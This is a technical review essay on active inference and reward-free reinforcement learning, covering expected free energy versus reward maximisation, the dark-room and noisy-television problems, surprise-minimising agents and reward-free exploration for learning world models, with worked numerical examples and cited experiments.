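Each expected log preference is the expected reward minus 1.408, which follows from the formula. A reward maximiser takes the careful route. An agent that minimises expected free energy takes the short cut, because its result is harder to predict and so the agent learns more from it. If we multiply the rewards by 4 before converting them to log preferences, the careful route is best under both scores. The ranking under expected free energy changes at a factor of about 2.2.

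This factor is the inverse temperature of a Boltzmann distribution. Gottwald and Braun explain that all outcomes are equally probable when it is zero, and that probability concentrates on the best outcome as it grows.

With mild preferences, the difference between the two scores can be large. A plan that led to the goal, the ice and the hole with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 would have a G of zero, because its outcomes would match the preferences perfectly. A plan that always reached the goal would have a G of 0.408. The agent would favour the first plan for its lower G, although it ends in the hole 9% of the time. Sajid and colleagues make the general point that maximising reward means spending as much time as possible in the best state, while matching a distribution means spending time in each state in proportion to its preferred probability.

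### When the two approaches choose the same plan

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) cites a 2023 proof by Lancelot Da Costa and others that minimising expected free energy can amount to maximising reward. The proof covers problems with a finite number of steps, whether or not the agent can see the state directly. The preferences are built from the rewards as above, and the agent must use sophisticated inference, a recursive form of planning that takes into account how it will react to later observations. The T-maze agent did this when it planned to follow the cue.

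The preferences also have to be sharp enough. An observation with n possible values can provide at most ln n nats of information, so over T steps two plans can differ in information gain by at most T × ln n. If their scaled expected rewards differ by more than this, information gain cannot change which plan ranks higher. On the lake, with three outcomes and one step, the limit is 1.10 nats. The two better plans differ by 0.05 in expected reward, so any scaling factor above 22 guarantees that they are ranked by expected reward, though 2.2 is enough here.

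When preferences are milder, or plans have equal expected reward, the agent can choose a plan for the information it would provide. This differs from plain reward maximisation, but reinforcement learning can reproduce it with an intrinsic reward for information.

### A comparison on the frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues tested the equivalence on a 3 × 3 version of FrozenLake. One of two squares holds a Frisbee and the other has a hole, and the agent has 15 moves. They set different rewards for the reinforcement learning agents and gave the active inference agent matching preferences. The table gives the average score, with the average number of moves in brackets. A score of 100 means that the agent always reached the Frisbee.

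| Reward for Frisbee / hole / other squares | Q-learning | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 (15.0) | 39.9 (9.2) | 44.0 (8.7) |
| 0 / −100 / 0 | 0 (15.0) | 0 (15.0) | 0 (15.0) |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 95.3 (3.6) | 99.7 (3.0) | 99.5 (3.1) |
| 100 / −100 / −10 | 96.5 (3.4) | 99.8 (3.0) | 99.6 (3.0) |

The Bayesian agent behaves almost identically to the active inference agent in every row. When only the hole matters, all three agents stay away from it until their moves run out. In the first row, which is the no-reward test described earlier, Q-learning goes round in a circle, while the other two agents reach the Frisbee on some of their walks.

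In another test, the Frisbee and the hole changed places several times over 500 episodes. The active inference agent scored 98.9, and the reinforcement learning agents scored between 64 and 66. The gap came from a difference in the agents' models, not from doing without reward. The active inference agent's model had a hidden variable for which of the two squares held the Frisbee, so after one bad episode it could infer that they had swapped. The Bayesian agent had no such variable and had to outweigh all its earlier experience, which took longer at each swap. Sajid and colleagues accept that it might have done as well with a richer model.

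### Preferences set by a designer

In most simulations the designer chooses the preferences, and Torresan and colleagues measured how much that choice matters. Their agents had to get from one corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite corner in four moves. They could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on the goal square, and a soft one spread it over the squares according to their distance from the goal. Some agents also had shaped preferences, which marked out a route by setting a different target for each step.

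All ten agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped preferences took longer to learn and still failed occasionally later on. Without shaping, agents learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 but soon recovered. Among these unshaped agents, those with soft preferences did slightly better, spending 15% of their time at the goal, against 14.2% for those with hard preferences. The maximum was 20%, because agents could be at the goal only on the last of the five steps. The unshaped agents learned more about how the grid worked and found all six routes to the goal, while the shaped agents kept to one.

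The failures without shaping occur because the score can penalize a plan that the agent knows will reach the goal more than a plan it has hardly tried. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight squares. The known plan passes through three other squares before the goal, and each of those steps adds 4.61 to the risk, for a total of 13.9. Under the untried plan, the agent predicts that it could be on any of the nine squares with equal probability after each move. The risk is then only 1.91 per step, or 7.6 over four steps, because a flat distribution is closer to the preferences than a confident forecast of a square other than the goal.

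The agent's score therefore favours the unfamiliar plan over one it knows will work. A reward maximiser that used the same log preferences as rewards would choose the known route, which totals −13.9 against −16.4 for the unfamiliar plan. Torresan and colleagues regard the effect as an implicit drive to explore. It also means that a designer can't rely on even a strong preference for the goal to make the agent go there.

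### Preferences from the body or from experience

Animals have no designer to set their preferences, so defenders of active inference usually trace the basic ones to bodily needs, such as keeping blood sugar within a survivable range. In their 2012 paper, Friston and colleagues compare natural selection to a statistician choosing between models, where the expectations a species inherits are one of the models chosen. This explains where such preferences come from, but each animal still starts life with them.

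Preferences can also be learned. Sajid and colleagues removed all preferences from their FrozenLake agent and had it count the outcomes it observed, so that it came to prefer frequent ones. If the agent starts with a count of 1 for each of three outcomes and then observes a hole at the same time step in five episodes, the counts for that step become 6, 1 and 1. The hole now has a preferred probability of 0.75 and the Frisbee 0.125. An agent that fell into a hole could not get out, so it kept observing the hole, and some agents came to seek it. Others happened to find the Frisbee repeatedly and came to seek that instead. When the agents also had to learn what each square contained, exploration competed with the growing preference, but after five trials they went straight to the hole.

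Sajid and colleagues count such an agent as successful because it has settled into consistent behaviour. An engineer who wanted it to fetch the Frisbee would disagree. The experiment shows that an agent can acquire a goal no one gave it, though the designers chose the rule that makes it prefer what it encounters often.

*Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to model how infants begin to reach for things. The "self-prior" is a learned distribution of the agent's past sensations, which the agent uses as its preference distribution. In the simpler of two simulations, the agent's right hand moved between five positions, three of them over touch sensors on the left arm. The agent first moved at random for 10,000 steps. It felt touch only at the sensor under its hand, and none when the hand was off the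 arm, so it experienced just five combinations of touch and hand position.

The researchers then put a sticker on the arm at position 1, which produced a constant touch there. When the hand was anywhere else, the agent felt a touch that its hand wasn't causing, which had never happened before. The sensation was familiar only when the hand was on the sticker, and the agent moved its hand there. When the researchers moved the sticker to position 3, the agent's hand followed it. Before the random movements, the agent preferred all sensations equally and had not reacted to a sticker.

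Next, the agent took 20,000 more random steps with the sticker at position 3. Afterwards it no longer reached for a sticker there, but it still reached for one at position 1. Curiosity cannot explain the reaching, because the agent's model of the arm was exact and fixed from the start, so it had no information to gain. The extra steps changed what the agent pursued without changing its knowledge of how actions work.

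The larger simulation used neural networks, a jointed arm and a grid of 80 × 30 touch sensors. The agent could remove the sticker by holding its hand there for ten steps, and it learned its world model along with everything else. The agent reached for the sticker and kept touching it until it came off. But this result depended more on the designers than the name "self-prior" implies. Half of the recorded episodes included a sticker, but the researchers selected the self-prior's data so that only about 5% of the episodes used to train it did. If the self-prior had learned from all the episodes equally, stickers would have been a familiar sensation.

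Kim and colleagues point out that agents described as working without external rewards usually have targets that the experimenter fixed in advance. For example, a robot that keeps its battery at 50% may calculate the shortfall itself, but the experimenter chose the 50%. In their own simulations, the target is the self-prior, a predictive model learned from the agent's sensations. The designers still decided which sensations count, how fast the self-prior learns and that the agent should seek what is familiar. They could have used the same model only to detect unusual sensations, and it produced reaching because they made it the target for planning.

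### Is a preference just a reward by another name?

Critics start from the conversion formula but also have other arguments. Torresan and colleagues argue that specifying a preference distribution is the same task as designing a reward function. A hard preference corresponds to a reward that the agent gets only at the goal, and a soft preference corresponds to a reward that grows as the agent approaches it. Preference shaping corresponds to the intermediate rewards that reinforcement learning engineers have long used. In larger applications, researchers often feed the environment's reward to an active inference agent as an observation and tell the agent to prefer high values, so the agent does receive an external reward signal. Torresan and colleagues conclude that the agent needs something to direct its learning, and that how well it uses that signal may matter more than what the signal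 is called.

Defenders reply that the change of name changes what the theory can explain. Sajid and colleagues give the example of someone who goes to a café for coffee. Saying that the person goes because coffee is rewarding is circular if our evidence that it is rewarding is that the person goes. If the goal is part of the agent's model, we can ask how it got there, as we can for any other belief. It may come from evolution or from the agent's own experience. The self-prior experiment gives this argument some support. The agent loses interest in a sticker it has lived with, which a preference learned from experience would predict but a fixed reward for touching stickers would not.

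But this advantage comes from learning the preferences, and a reinforcement learning agent could learn them too by rewarding itself for familiar sensations. The appeal to survival can also become circular. In 2009, Friston and colleagues wrote that a type of organism exists because its states have low entropy, and that its states have low entropy because it exists. They concluded that calling such an organism optimal would be tautological.

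Friston and colleagues also argued in 2012 that prior beliefs can describe behaviour that no value function can. An agent that always moves towards higher value can't go round in a loop, because it would have to return to a lower value. Walking and handwriting involve many such looping movements, which are easy to specify as expected paths. The argument works against value functions that depend only on the state. But a reward that also depends on time could specify a loop just as well, by rewarding the agent for being in the right place at each moment. Torresan and colleagues' shaped preferences work this way on their grid.

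The critics are right that, computationally, the preference distribution serves as a reward function when an agent has fixed preferences and a known model. The remaining difference is a bonus for gaining information. The theory does make the origin of goals a research question, as its defenders say, but calling goals expectations doesn't answer it.

These agents are "without reward" only in the sense that they have no external reward signal, and even that is true only of those that don't receive the environment's reward as an observation. All of them minimise a scalar score, and nearly all have preferences or acquire them. The closest to an exception is Sajid and colleagues' agent with permanently flat preferences, which has no reason to go anywhere in particular once it knows the lake's layout. In the longer test, it reached the Frisbee in about half of its episodes and the hole in the rest,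 because finding either one reveals where the other is.

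## Why does an agent that avoids surprise not settle in the dullest place?

An agent with flat preferences has no reason to be in one place rather than another once it knows its surroundings. But according to active inference, every agent keeps its surprise low, which seems to give them all a reason to go where the least happens. Critics call this the dark-room problem.

### The dark-room objection

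*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) explains that an agent that acts can lower its surprise by choosing what to observe. In an empty, silent, unlit room, its sensations would be constant, and it would soon predict them almost perfectly. If its only aim is to minimise prediction error, it should look for such a room and never leave. Animals forage, play and explore, so either they have some other aim or "minimising prediction error" does not mean what it seems to.

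*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) defines the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised the weighted sum of its prediction errors. This state need not be a literal dark room. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) describes moving there as a way to "hack" the aim of minimising error.

Defenders of the theory gave an answer in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The philosopher, Andy Clark, returned to the problem in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (The Brains Blog, 2015), where he imagined an agent drawn to quiet corners where its predictions of darkness, silence and lack of food all come true.

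### An example with three rooms

Suppose an agent can measure the brightness of three rooms. Each room has a fixed true brightness, which the agent does not know. Each reading is the true brightness plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the quiet room, 0.3 in the middle room and 0.6 in the noisy room. The agent knows these noise levels. Its initial belief about each room's true brightness is a bell curve with a variance of 1.

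Let v be the variance of the agent's belief about a room and σ² the variance of the noise there. The expected squared error of its next prediction is v + σ², and the information gain from the next reading is ½ ln(1 + v/σ²). Each reading reduces v but not σ², so the expected squared error can't fall below σ², which is 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.36 in the three rooms.

| Room | Squared error, 1st reading | Squared error, 101st reading | Information gain, 1st reading | Information gain, 2nd reading | Information gain, 101st reading |
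|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1.0025 | 0.0025 | 2.997 | 0.346 | 0.005 |
| Middle | 1.0900 | 0.0909 | 1.247 | 0.325 | 0.005 |
| Noisy | 1.3600 | 0.3636 | 0.665 | 0.276 | 0.005 |

An agent that minimises error chooses the quiet room both before and after learning. At first the expected error hardly differs between rooms, because most of it comes from the agent's ignorance. After 100 readings in each room, the expected error in the noisy room is 144 times that in the quiet one. An agent that maximises error starts in the noisy room. It then tries each of the other rooms once, because a room it has never visited is still hard to predict, and returns to the noisy room and stays there.

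An agent that seeks information also starts in the quiet room, because it learns more from a clear reading than from a blurred one. But one reading there is nearly enough, so it takes its second reading in the middle room and its third in the noisy one. It keeps rotating among the rooms as it learns less from each new reading. After 100 readings in each room, it has almost nothing left to learn in any of them and hardly prefers one to another.

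The three agents behave most differently if they have already spent a long time in the quiet room and know nothing about the other rooms. The error minimiser then stays, the error maximiser goes to the noisy room, and the information seeker goes to the middle room.

### Organisms expect food and light

The usual answer is that surprise depends on the agent's model, so even a steady sensation can be surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, H[S], from their average surprise under the agent's model, H[S|m]. In a dark room, H[S] is low, but H[S|m] is high for an animal whose model predicts light and regular meals. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human does not expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might.

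We can check this reply in the three rooms. Suppose the agent now knows them all. The quiet room is dark, with a brightness of 0, while the other two have a brightness of 1. The agent's model firmly predicts readings around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its average surprise is then 5.28 nats in the quiet room, 0.21 in the middle room and 1.71 in the noisy one, so the agent goes to the middle room, which is consistent with the reply.

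But if someone puts a steady lamp in the quiet room and raises its brightness to 1, the average surprise there drops to −0.27, and the agent now prefers that room. (Surprise can be negative for continuous quantities, because a probability density can be greater than 1.) The agent's expectation of light kept it out of the dark but gave it no reason to avoid a place where nothing happens. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* accordingly treats avoiding impoverished places and exploring new ones as separate questions.

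The expectation also has to persist despite contrary evidence. If the agent learned from its time in the dark as it learns about everything else, it would come to expect darkness, much as some of the FrozenLake agents came to seek the hole they kept falling into. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark therefore propose that some predictions about the body are innate and have high precision, meaning the agent holds them firmly. Other predictions gain precision through habit or through learning from parents and peers. Because the predictions have no fixed ranking, the proposal can accommodate the hunger striker.

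Sun and Firestone summarise a proposed answer in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. An agent that predicts a full stomach but finds itself hungry accumulates prediction error, which it can reduce by eating. But if the prediction persists through hunger and the agent acts to make it true, it is a prior preference. The answer therefore solves the dark-room problem by reintroducing preferences. Defenders of active inference can accept this, but it means that prediction error alone cannot explain the agent's behaviour.

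Calling such predictions optimistic doesn't explain why an agent avoids dull places either. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* dismisses the dark-room objection because surprise depends on the model, but it also points out that an agent whose model predicted darkness would be just as "optimistic" in looking for it. So the content of the predictions determines what the agent seeks, and the theory has to explain where that content comes from. *The Problems with Prediction* raises three related worries: whether the theory has empirical content when applied very widely, which surroundings it implies an organism should seek, and whether it can account for exploration there.

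Klein makes a related complaint in his reply to Sun and Firestone. A theory of grammar can produce all the right sentences and still be wrong about how people produce them. Similarly, a set of predictions that reproduces an animal's behaviour may not describe what motivates the animal, given the limits on a brain's space, speed and energy.

### Momentary and long-run surprise

Another reply is that a dark room keeps surprise low only for a short time. The animal inside will get hungry and cold, and the state of its body will leave the range in which it can survive. An agent that minimises surprise over its lifetime should accept some surprise now to avoid much more later.

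*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that accepted higher surprise early in an episode and had much lower surprise afterwards. In a simulated maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, which can escape through doors into a room they cannot enter. The doors change position in every episode, so looking for them is surprising at first, but the safe room is much more predictable than being chased. The agent learned to search for the doors only when the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Without the bonus, it didn't explore enough to reach the safe room.

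The result also exposes a gap in the earlier claim by Friston and colleagues, in *What is value*, that minimising surprise at each moment guarantees a low long-run average. An agent that minimises surprise moment by moment will not reach the safe room if it must first accept more surprise to get there. The long-run reply therefore holds only for an agent that plans, or one that has learned from the whole course of earlier episodes.

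The reply also depends on something eventually going wrong in the room. An agent with plenty of food and reliable heating would have no reason to go out, and in HauntedHouse the agent searches in order to reach a quiet room. Sun and Firestone object that much of what people do is hard to explain as a way of making the future more predictable. People dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and sometimes seek out surprise for the thrill. A defender can always suggest that riding a rollercoaster improves the rider's model of the world, but would need evidence that people ride for that reason.

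### Leaving the room to learn

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that minimising expected free energy leads to curious actions, which take an agent out of dark rooms. The information seeker in our example leaves the quiet room because it can learn more elsewhere, even though it has no preference for food or light.

Three of the letter's four authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, have argued elsewhere that the curiosity in expected free energy is built into its definition. If they are right, the reply works by adding a second aim, gaining information, to the aim of avoiding surprise.

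Either way, the effect wears off in a world that doesn't change. Once the agent knows all three rooms, it has no information to gain, and expected free energy equals the average surprise we calculated above, if the agent's preferences match its model's predictions. Expected free energy is −0.27 for the quiet room with the lamp and 0.21 for the middle room. The middle room has the lower risk, because its readings match the preferences exactly, but the quiet room's lower ambiguity outweighs this. So the agent explores, then settles in the dullest room that is bright enough. It keeps exploring only if the world keeps changing or it prefers variety for its own sake.

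### The noisy television

If avoiding prediction error leads an agent to stay in a dark room, an obvious remedy is to reward it for finding prediction error instead. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, and it often works. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents trained only on a curiosity reward learned to play many Atari games.

The method has the opposite flaw, because it rewards the agent for watching randomness. A television showing static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent keeps earning reward and has no reason to leave. Even an agent with a perfect model of the environment seeks whatever is most random, because its expected reward is the entropy of what happens next. The 2018 study put a television in a maze, gave the agents an action for changing the channel, and confirmed that randomness can be a problem in practice.

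*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, real randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a failure of training to find the best model. Only the first is a good reason to keep looking. The other three can trap an agent. Even a perfectly regular pattern can act as a noisy television if it is too complicated for the agent's model.

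In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured the damage in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent's model had to predict the pattern from the cell's position. After 35,000 steps, they tested the model on the learnable half only.

| How the agent chose where to go | Average error on the learnable cells |
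|---|---|
| Reward for prediction error | 7.11 |
| Reward for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Reward for the drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Random moves | 2.35 |
| Reward for error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| The same, with the true noise floor supplied | 1.74 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned nothing useful about the learnable half of the grid. It had moved to the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Random moves did well partly because the grid had no obstacles, so an agent moving randomly could easily wander into the learnable half.

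The best practical method in the table is Bhaskara and Wang's own. A second network learns how much error will remain at each place after training, and the agent is rewarded only for error above that level. In our three rooms, this reward would equal v, which starts at 1 everywhere. After ten readings in each room, it would be 0.035 in the noisy room and under 0.001 in the quiet one. The agent would still favour the noisy room for a time, because its true brightness takes longest to learn, but the reward there would shrink towards zero.

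Other researchers have used similar corrections. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) uses a network that estimates how much of its own error is due to noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, instead reward improvement, which they measure by comparing the model's error with the error expected of its previous version.

Hou and colleagues tested their method in a version of the mountain-car problem with an added action that produced random observations. This noise reduced their agent's coverage of the possible states from 77% to 67%. The coverage of an agent rewarded for prediction error in learned features of the observations fell from 91% to 13%. Without the noise, however, Hou and colleagues' method covered fewer states than four of the six other methods.

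Information gain in active inference should resist noise because it measures changes in the agent's beliefs, not prediction errors. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) reports that Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) found that agents built on the free energy principle fell into noise traps when they were curious about prediction error, and were more robust when they were curious about hidden states.

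### Surprise minimisers in unstable worlds

A dark room keeps prediction error low because it stays quiet if left alone. Berseth and colleagues say that many environments used to test reinforcement learning are similarly stable. They argue that in more realistic environments, natural forces and other agents constantly disrupt things, and keeping life predictable takes skill. For example, a robot left outdoors faces changing weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar work, but once it is built, conditions inside are stable.

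Their agent uses the states it has visited so far in an episode to estimate how probable each state is. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the estimated probability of the state it has just reached, so familiar states give the highest reward. The policy also receives the current estimate as an input, because the agent's actions affect which states will be familiar later. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on this intrinsic reward.

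In Tetris, pieces keep falling and the board fills up in new ways unless the player clears rows. The surprise minimiser learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, doing as well as an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise minimiser learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained to minimise surprise learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it, whereas novelty seekers jumped off.

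These agents acquired skills without acquiring a world model in the narrow sense. The reward came from a model of how often states occur, which doesn't predict what an action will do, and the learning algorithms adjusted the policy directly from experience. The model worked more like a preference distribution. When the researchers preloaded it with a chequered Tetris board, the agent tried to build that pattern.

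### How much depends on the environment

Berseth and colleagues chose these tasks because they were unstable, and proposed a measure of instability. They took the entropy of the states visited by a surprise minimiser and by a novelty seeker, subtracted the entropy for an agent acting at random from each, and added the two differences. A negative total means the environment is disorderly by default and an agent can mainly make it more orderly. The total was −10.4 for Tetris and −43.4 for one of the Doom scenarios, but +14.3 for the Atari game Berzerk. Most of the Atari games they examined had no clearly negative total, and they expected their method to do poorly on those. In a static world, the least surprising policy may be to do nothing, and a grid-world agent discussed later came to prefer its quietest zone.

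*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent that avoids surprise may stay still or act, depending on its environment. In a maze where nothing else moved, an agent trained to minimise surprise stood still, while one trained to maximise it explored and found the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the maximiser avoided the butterflies, while the minimiser caught them because each catch removed a source of disorder.

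The researchers then built an agent that chooses between the two aims. After each episode, it compares the entropy of its states with that of a random agent, and it comes to favour whichever aim makes the difference larger. It explored the maze, played Tetris well, and caught more than half the butterflies on a large grid. But when butterflies were very dense, even a random agent caught many, so the adaptive agent avoided them because that made a bigger difference to entropy. In simplified versions of Seaquest and Space Invaders, an agent trained on the game's score ended up with about the same entropy as a random one, so controlling entropy was a poor guide to playing well.

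The outcome also depends on what the agent can sense. Berseth and colleagues note that adding or removing a type of observation changes what surprises the agent and therefore how it behaves. A designer can control much of what a surprise minimiser does by choosing its sensors and environment, without writing a reward for the task.

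## Can artificial agents learn a useful world model without reward?

The agents that learned to play Tetris and dodge fireballs by minimising surprise did not learn to predict the effects of their actions, so they could not plan if the task changed. An agent with a world model could plan for a task it has never practised. To test whether an agent can learn such a model without reward, researchers let it explore before they choose a task for it.

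### Exploration first, reward later

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical problem with two phases. In the first phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes, each H steps long, and records its states and actions but receives no reward. In the second phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must use only its records to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best achievable. The question is how many episodes of exploration the agent needs.

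An agent that moves at random can take far too long to explore its environment. Suppose a corridor has 20 doors, and at each one, one of four actions opens the door and the other three send the agent back to the start. An agent that acts at random gets through all 20 doors about once in a trillion attempts.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm explores more systematically:

1. For every state and time step, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and uses an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that collect it. On arrival the agent picks an action at random, so that it tries all of them.
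2. It runs these policies in random order and records what happens.
3. It estimates the transition function by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
4. When the real reward function arrives, it plans in the estimated model.

The agent is therefore reward-free only in the weak sense, because it trains on rewards it has made up. It learns a world model in the narrow sense, but the model isn't accurate everywhere. Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could gather enough data about them. The algorithm ignores any state that even the best policy for reaching it has less than an ε/(2SH²) chance of reaching, where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so ignoring one state at one time step lowers the expected total reward by at most H times that probability. Ignoring all S × H combinations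 lowers it by at most ε/2. With 100 states, 20 steps and an ε of 0.1, the algorithm can ignore a state that the agent could reach less than once in 800,000 episodes on average. The guarantee covers only the quality of the plans, so the model may be badly wrong about states that hardly affect them.

Jin and colleagues proved that on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes of exploration are enough, where A is the number of actions, and that any method needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) raised the lower bound to S²AH³/ε² for environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. An algorithm from 2021 achieves this bound, so the number of episodes needed in these environments is known up to logarithmic factors. The table compares this problem with easier versions.

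| What the records must be good enough for | Episodes needed (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| One reward function | SAH³/ε² |
| M reward functions fixed in advance | SAH³ log(M)/ε² |
| Every possible reward function | S²AH³/ε² |

The middle row comes from *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Preparing for a thousand fixed tasks takes only about three times as much exploration as preparing for ten. Preparing for every possible task takes S times as much as preparing for one, where S is the number of states, as *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found. The factor of S arises because an agent with one reward function needs to know only the average value of what follows each action, which it can estimate to within ε from about 1/ε² samples. To prepare for every reward function, it must learn a full world model, meaning the whole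 distribution over the S possible next states, and this takes about S/ε² samples.

The bound for a limited number of reward functions in *Improved Bounds* has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε. For 100 states and 20 steps, this term is larger than the first unless ε is below 0.0005, which is far more accuracy than most uses need. The bound in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* has no such term.

All of this assumes that the agent can directly observe a finite list of states and that it returns to the start after every episode. An agent with a camera would almost never see the same image twice, so counting transitions would not work. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) relaxes the first assumption for environments that follow a linear rule in a set of known features. Its agent explores using a bonus for uncertainty in place of the reward. Outside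 these cases, the evidence comes from experiments.

### Models that only have to predict value

Many well-known agents learn their models with a reward from the start. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) mastered Go, chess, shogi and a large set of Atari games without being told the rules. It converts the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how the list changes after each imagined move. It is trained to use this list to predict the reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the move that a deeper search would choose. It is not trained to predict the next position, so it can leave out anything on the screen that doesn't affect those three predictions.

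In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues called this kind of accuracy value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state always gives the same result under both models.

Suppose pressing a button turns a lamp red with probability 0.45, turns it blue with probability 0.45, and otherwise leaves it dark. Either colour is worth 1 and darkness is worth 0. A model that predicts red with probability 0.9 and never predicts blue gives the button an expected value of 0.9, which is correct. But its error as a world model in the narrow sense is 0.45. If the task changes so that only blue has value, the model gives the button a value of 0 when the true value is 0.45, and the agent stops pressing it.

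Requiring a model to get more value functions right rules out more incorrect models. If it must get all of them right, only a model with the true transition probabilities qualifies. The first and last rows of the table differ in this way. A model that serves one reward can be easier to learn because it contains less information, but for the same reason, its success at one task is weak evidence that it would help with another.

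### How Plan2Explore works

Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues published in 2020, brought the two-phase idea to agents that learn from camera images. It works as follows:

1. The agent gathers some experience and trains a world model on it. One network compresses each image into a list of numbers, and another predicts how the list will change after each action.
2. The agent also trains several small networks to predict the next list from the current one and the action. The networks start from different random settings, so they agree where the agent has plenty of data and differ where it has little.
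3. From situations it has already met, the agent runs the world model forward without acting. At each imagined step, the variance among the small networks' predictions serves as an intrinsic reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an exploration policy on these imagined trajectories.
4. The agent follows this policy in the real environment, adds the new experience to its records and goes back to the first step.
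5. After exploration, the researchers supply a reward for a task. The agent trains a new policy for it inside the world model, then tries the policy in the environment either at once (a zero-shot test) or after a little practice (a few-shot test).

Using disagreement as the reward helps with the noisy-television problem. Suppose five networks predict a coin toss, scored 0 or 1, as 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their variance is 0.04. With enough data they all predict 0.5 and the variance falls to zero, so the agent gets no further reward from watching the coin. The squared error of each prediction stays at 0.25, however much data the networks see.

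Planning in imagination also lets Plan2Explore look for places where the networks are likely to disagree before it visits them. An agent with ordinary curiosity has to visit a place to find out that it is novel, and by then it is less novel. In tests on simulated bodies seen through a camera, Plan2Explore performed nearly as well as an agent that had the task reward throughout.

### A comparison of 24 intrinsic objectives

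Disagreement is one of many possible intrinsic rewards, which researchers had mostly tested in different systems. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) put 24 of these rewards into one system that follows the Plan2Explore method. They sort the rewards into three families.

| Family | Number | What the agent earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | Predictions that are wrong, uncertain or improving |
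| Entropy | 4 | Reaching states unlike those it has visited before |
| Competency | 11 | Behaviour whose effects are easy to tell apart |

They also compared three ways of learning the compressed description of what the agent senses. DreamerV3, the standard version, reconstructs each observation from its description. NE-Dreamer predicts the description of the next observation. R2-Dreamer aligns its internal state with the description of the current observation and discourages different parts of the description from repeating each other. None of these three methods needs a reward. By contrast, TD-MPC2, another recent system, learns its model partly by predicting reward and value.

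The most useful part of the design is that Keller and colleagues blocked rewards from adjusting the world model directly. The intrinsic reward trained the exploration policy, so it could affect the model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. During exploration, the system also used the task rewards that the agent happened to encounter to train a separate reward predictor, and trained a task policy inside the world model on the predicted rewards. Training these "task heads" changed neither the world model nor the exploration policy.

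"Zero-shot" here means that the agent had collected no experience in pursuit of the task. The system still had information about reward, which it needed to identify the task. In the setting of Jin and colleagues, the planner receives the whole reward function, but here a predictor has to learn rewards from the events that exploration reaches. If exploration never reaches a rewarded event, the predictor cannot learn its value, and the agent will do badly even if its world model is good.

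The first test used 25 control tasks with simulated bodies, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The agent sensed its own joints and had a million steps to explore. Many of the exploration objectives then led to task policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task reward. Keller and colleagues averaged over the middle half of the 25 results, so an agent could fail at six tasks and still match the reward-trained agent by this measure. Even so, exploring without a task had given the agent enough knowledge for most of the tasks.

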